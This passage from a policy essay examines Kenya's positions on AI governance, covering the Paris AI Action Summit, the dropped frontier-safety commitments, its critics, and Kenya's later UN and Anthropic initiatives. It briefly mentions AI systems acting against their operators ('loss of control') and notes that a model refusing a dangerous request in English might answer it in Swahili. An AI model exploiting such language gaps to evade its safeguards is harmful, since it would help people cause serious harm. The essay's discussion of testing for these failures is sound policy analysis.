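Kabogo and Thigo wrote that the key priorities "include" these four, so they did not present the list as complete. Thigo's other writing also makes it unlikely that they rejected the two missing priorities. In the Abu Dhabi article, he warned against "monopolistic control" of AI, which is close to the Statement's language on market concentration. But their account of the Charter also left out the power of the largest companies.

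The signatories reaffirmed a commitment to start a global dialogue on AI and an independent scientific panel, both under the UN. Kenya seems to have taken this commitment seriously. Citizen Digital's *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance* describes six months of negotiations in New York before countries agreed to create the two bodies. The UN Secretary-General said Kenya's contributions had helped achieve a rare unanimity.

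Kabogo and Thigo probably shortened the second priority just to save space. The cut looks more significant because it removed "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy", but it also removed "inclusive", and inclusivity was one of the three principles they said had guided Kenya in Paris. In the Abu Dhabi article, Thigo wrote that Kenya's own AI principles aimed at a "safe, secure, inclusive, sustainable and trustworthy digital future". Still, Kabogo and Thigo did not mention the Statement's paragraph on safety, and a Kenyan who read only their joint article would not learn that this series of summits had begun with a focus on the dangers of AI.

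### Who signed

Kenya signed the declaration, along with 57 other countries (counting the Vatican), the European Union and the African Union Commission, according to the Canadian government's list. The other African countries that signed were Djibouti, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa.

Kabogo and Thigo's figure of over 100 countries is therefore too high by more than 40 as a count of signatories, though it fits the attendance. Sources differ slightly on the number of signatories. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the American think tank CSIS, gives 61. Another copy of the AI Action Summit text has 73 entries because it includes organisations such as UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face. It also lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia.

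The United States and Britain were the most prominent countries that refused to sign. A British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with harder questions of national security. In *The Paris AI Summit*, published two days after the summit, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green thought Britain also wanted to stay aligned with the United States.

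American officials reportedly disliked the Statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a Times report that they had also wanted no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. The final text, which China signed, mentions the environment and the UN but not existential risk. A draft dated 30 January did not mention existential risk either, so last-minute American pressure cannot explain the omission.

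### From Bletchley Park to Paris

Frontier safety is work on severe risks from the most capable AI models, such as misuse for attacks or loss of human control. It was the main topic of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain limited attendance to about 100 people from 30 countries. The governments there, including Kenya's, declared that AI "poses significant risks", such as deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control".

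At the Seoul summit, companies promised to write safety frameworks. Governments agreed to define thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless its developer took precautions, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Transformer's *Leaked*, which published the January draft of the Statement, pointed out that the French organisers had included neither thresholds nor a plan to develop them.

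The final text has none either, and its single paragraph on safety is the same as in the draft. The signatories say there that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", commend the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, and note the voluntary commitments made at them. They promise to keep addressing the risks to "information integrity" (broadly, the reliability of what people read and see), but do not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. CSIS wrote that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. That is a slight exaggeration, since the declaration still uses the word "safety", though it omits the work that governments had promised in Seoul.

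The change was deliberate. Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity, and France used the summit to announce more than €109 billion in planned investment. Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. US Vice President JD Vance told the other leaders that he was "not here to talk about AI safety".

Many of the companies that made promises in Seoul had kept them by February, but none presented its safety framework at the summit. They talked about new products instead. Researchers who wanted to discuss loss of control did so at side events. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

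### Critics of the Statement

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a company statement. He expected AI systems comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027, and thought governments were moving too slowly to prepare for them. He wanted the next summit to focus on AI's security risks, its effects on jobs and the economy, and keeping democracies ahead in the technology.

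On security, Amodei wanted governments to make companies be open about the safety plans they had already agreed to follow. He also wanted governments to help measure whether models could assist with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or could become dangerous by acting on their own. Outside evaluators would do some of the testing.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign the Statement, which it considered vague and unambitious. Max Tegmark, its co-founder, called ambiguous pledges "a step backwards", the Deccan Herald reported. Herbie Bradley, who used to work at Britain's AI safety institute, told Transformer that the draft contained nothing but "platitudes".

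Tasioulas and colleagues, by contrast, welcomed the move away from what they called "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats, and towards human rights, inclusion, sustainability and work. They also repeated the point in Vance's speech that companies calling for safety rules are often large ones that would benefit if regulation kept out new competitors. This suspicion also applies to Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, sells frontier models, although the testing he asked for would have covered those models too.

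The earlier summits had also been narrow. By CSIS's count, only 11 governments, mostly Western, signed the Seoul declaration. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reports that experts and civil society groups at the time worried that a few companies dominated the safety field. They wanted more say for workers and the wider public, and tests of how AI systems affect people in real situations. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital thought Paris had made progress by recasting AI as "a public good".

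These are good reasons to add inequality, work and the environment to a summit's agenda, but much weaker reasons to drop the thresholds. A government that pays for Swahili datasets can also want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and one of France's five preparatory tracks was on trust and security.

Some people concerned about inequality also thought the summit had not dealt with it adequately. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) contains interviews with three civil society experts who had attended the summit or followed it closely. Nicolás Grossman, who directs a project that compares countries' responsible use of AI, said the summit had missed the chance to address "deep global inequalities" to which AI was contributing. Faisal Lalani, a researcher at the same organisation, accepted that poorer countries had been at the table,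 but he wanted future declarations to address their specific problems, include more commitments initiated by those countries, and eventually give them proportional representation in global governance.

Laura Kupe, the third expert, was more positive. She had helped run the CAS Strategies side event on 11 February, where Barbados's technology minister gave the keynote, and she hoped this sort of collaboration would continue. But attendees who spoke to Computer Weekly said the summit had done little to stop a few companies and countries from gaining more power over AI. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said the technology affected many countries that had no voice in shaping it.

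Amodei, Grossman and the Oxford scholars all described Paris as a missed opportunity, but they meant different opportunities. The Oxford scholars meant the chance for democracies to agree on how to regulate AI. The complaints share the point that the Statement committed its signatories to very little. Its practical measures were mainly the public-interest AI platform and new observatories to study AI's effects on energy and jobs.

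### Where Kenya stood

Kenya signed the Statement but also belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At the network's launch, three months before the Paris summit, participants spent two days on the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models (large models that developers adapt for many uses) and the risks of advanced AI systems. Some of this was frontier safety work. Thigo told the meeting that the network would foster "shared approaches to AI safety" and help all nations benefit from innovation, according to the Kenya News Agency.

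Kabogo and Thigo were proud of this membership and said it reflected Kenya's technical expertise. But they described the country's work in the network as testing models for bias and improving their accuracy in Swahili and other languages for which developers have little data. They did not name any model that Kenya had tested or give any results.

This work is useful, and it could also matter for severe risks. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer the same request in Swahili, and Kenyan testers would be well placed to find out. Kabogo and Thigo presented the testing as a way to make AI "inclusive" and representative of African cultures, and did not make this argument about severe risks.

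This reflects a disagreement about what safety means. The UN held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and its Secretary-General called on countries to align their testing of AI systems. Orembo (2026) replied in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that this assumed countries already agreed on what safety was. Orembo sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, but was writing as a researcher, not for the government. The complaint Thigo made about inclusivity in the Apolitical interview was similar.

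Thigo's view of regulation in the Abu Dhabi article also differed from that of the safety critics. He wanted "AI governance, not regulations at the first instance", with guardrails against "adverse risks". He thought decisions that affect millions of people should be fair, explainable and open to scrutiny, and should in most cases involve a human. He did not say what the adverse risks were, who would enforce the guardrails or when regulation should follow. In September 2026 Kenya was still working towards a national policy, according to Kimaiyo's *Kenya moves towards AI policy*.

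Vance also opposed hasty regulation, but he wanted to protect America's lead, while Thigo was worried about monopolies and wanted AI's benefits to reach poorer countries. More surprisingly, Amodei, the head of an AI company, was asking governments to enforce openness about safety plans, while Thigo, the envoy of a country with no frontier developers, preferred to leave regulation until later. Thigo's caution makes some sense for Kenya, where strict early rules would fall mostly on local start-ups and on foreign companies he hoped to attract, but it does little about dangerous models that others build.

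There is no record of Thigo dismissing severe risks as Bouverot did, but also little sign that he made them a priority. Kabogo came closer in a speech to the UN General Assembly, though that speech is not evidence of what Thigo thought. Kabogo warned of AI's misuse in "cyberattacks, disinformation, autonomous weapons, and mass surveillance", according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya takes centre stage in shaping Africa’s AI future*.

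The first *International AI Safety Report*, published shortly before the Paris summit, reviewed the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist, led the review. According to Amodei, the report found that general-purpose AI could contribute to catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Governments nominated members to its advisory panel, and Kenya nominated Nusu Mwamanzi. Thigo sat on the UN's advisory body, which did separate work, so he should not get credit for this report either.

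### Kenya's later work on AI risks

The next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, did not restore the commitments from Seoul. Eighty-six countries, this time including the United States, signed a declaration in favour of "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. The declaration relied on voluntary measures and contained no concrete commitments to regulate the technology, according to eNCA's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. Kenya's initiatives since Paris have mostly dealt with other kinds of risk.

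In December 2025 the UN Environment Assembly, meeting in Nairobi, adopted a Kenyan proposal as the first UN resolution on the environmental sustainability of AI. Orwongo (2025), in *Kenya takes global lead as Amb. Philip Thigo champions Africa's role*, credits Thigo with a pivotal part in it. After the vote Thigo said, "Africa cannot afford to be an observer in the age of intelligence".

The resolution requires the UN Environment Programme to report on AI's environmental benefits, risks and impacts. Opoku says in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* that the report will cover energy, water, minerals and electronic waste. Orwongo adds that the resolution calls for global standards and for help with "sovereign AI capabilities" in developing countries.

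This took forward one of the Paris summit's main themes. The Statement's signatories had welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, and the summit had also produced a Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, a forum for companies and others in the industry. A UN report is a modest result, but it does give a named organisation a task. The resolution covers AI's use of resources, not misuse or loss of control.

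In August 2026 Thigo named three risks that Kenya had to address as AI use grew. Capital FM's *Government Warns Against ‘Outsourcing Our Brains’ to AI* (2026) reports that he put the loss of human agency first, because people were "delegating our thinking to machines". The second was child safety. He said families were letting technology bring up their children, and he wanted them to understand it better, not ban it. The third was exclusion, since AI might develop too fast for many people to keep up and leave them without opportunities.

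When Thigo spoke of loss of human agency, he meant people relying on AI so much that they stop thinking for themselves, which could happen with a perfectly obedient chatbot. This differs from the loss of control that worries frontier safety researchers, who are mainly concerned with systems that act against their operators' wishes. Child safety and exclusion are serious problems too, but they do not depend on a model being at the frontier.

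The African safety initiative that Thigo described a month later is also mainly about children. It grew out of a session between Ruto and Macron at the Nairobi summit in May. Capital FM reported that Kenya was working on an AI safety declaration with Australia, Britain and other countries, but gave no text or date. Australia and Britain belong to the network of safety institutes, so they could bring experience of testing frontier models. The declaration could therefore cover more than child protection, but there is no evidence yet that it will.

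Kenya's joint declaration with Anthropic comes closest to frontier safety. Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026) reports that Abraham Korir Sing'Oei, the principal secretary for foreign affairs, signed it in New York on 22 September 2026, with Thigo as a witness. The declaration's subjects include "AI safety and evaluation". The two sides also recognised that Africa needed more capacity to help develop, evaluate and govern advanced AI systems.

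Evaluating advanced systems could include the tests for dangerous capabilities that Amodei had wanted on the agenda in Paris. Capital FM mentions no such tests, and Thigo's comments were about local expertise, stronger institutions, inclusive growth and control over data. The declaration is only a framework under which ministries and agencies can set up their own programmes with Anthropic. Kenyans may end up testing whether Claude, the company's AI model, helps with cyberattacks, or only checking its Swahili for mistakes, depending on what those ministries ask for.
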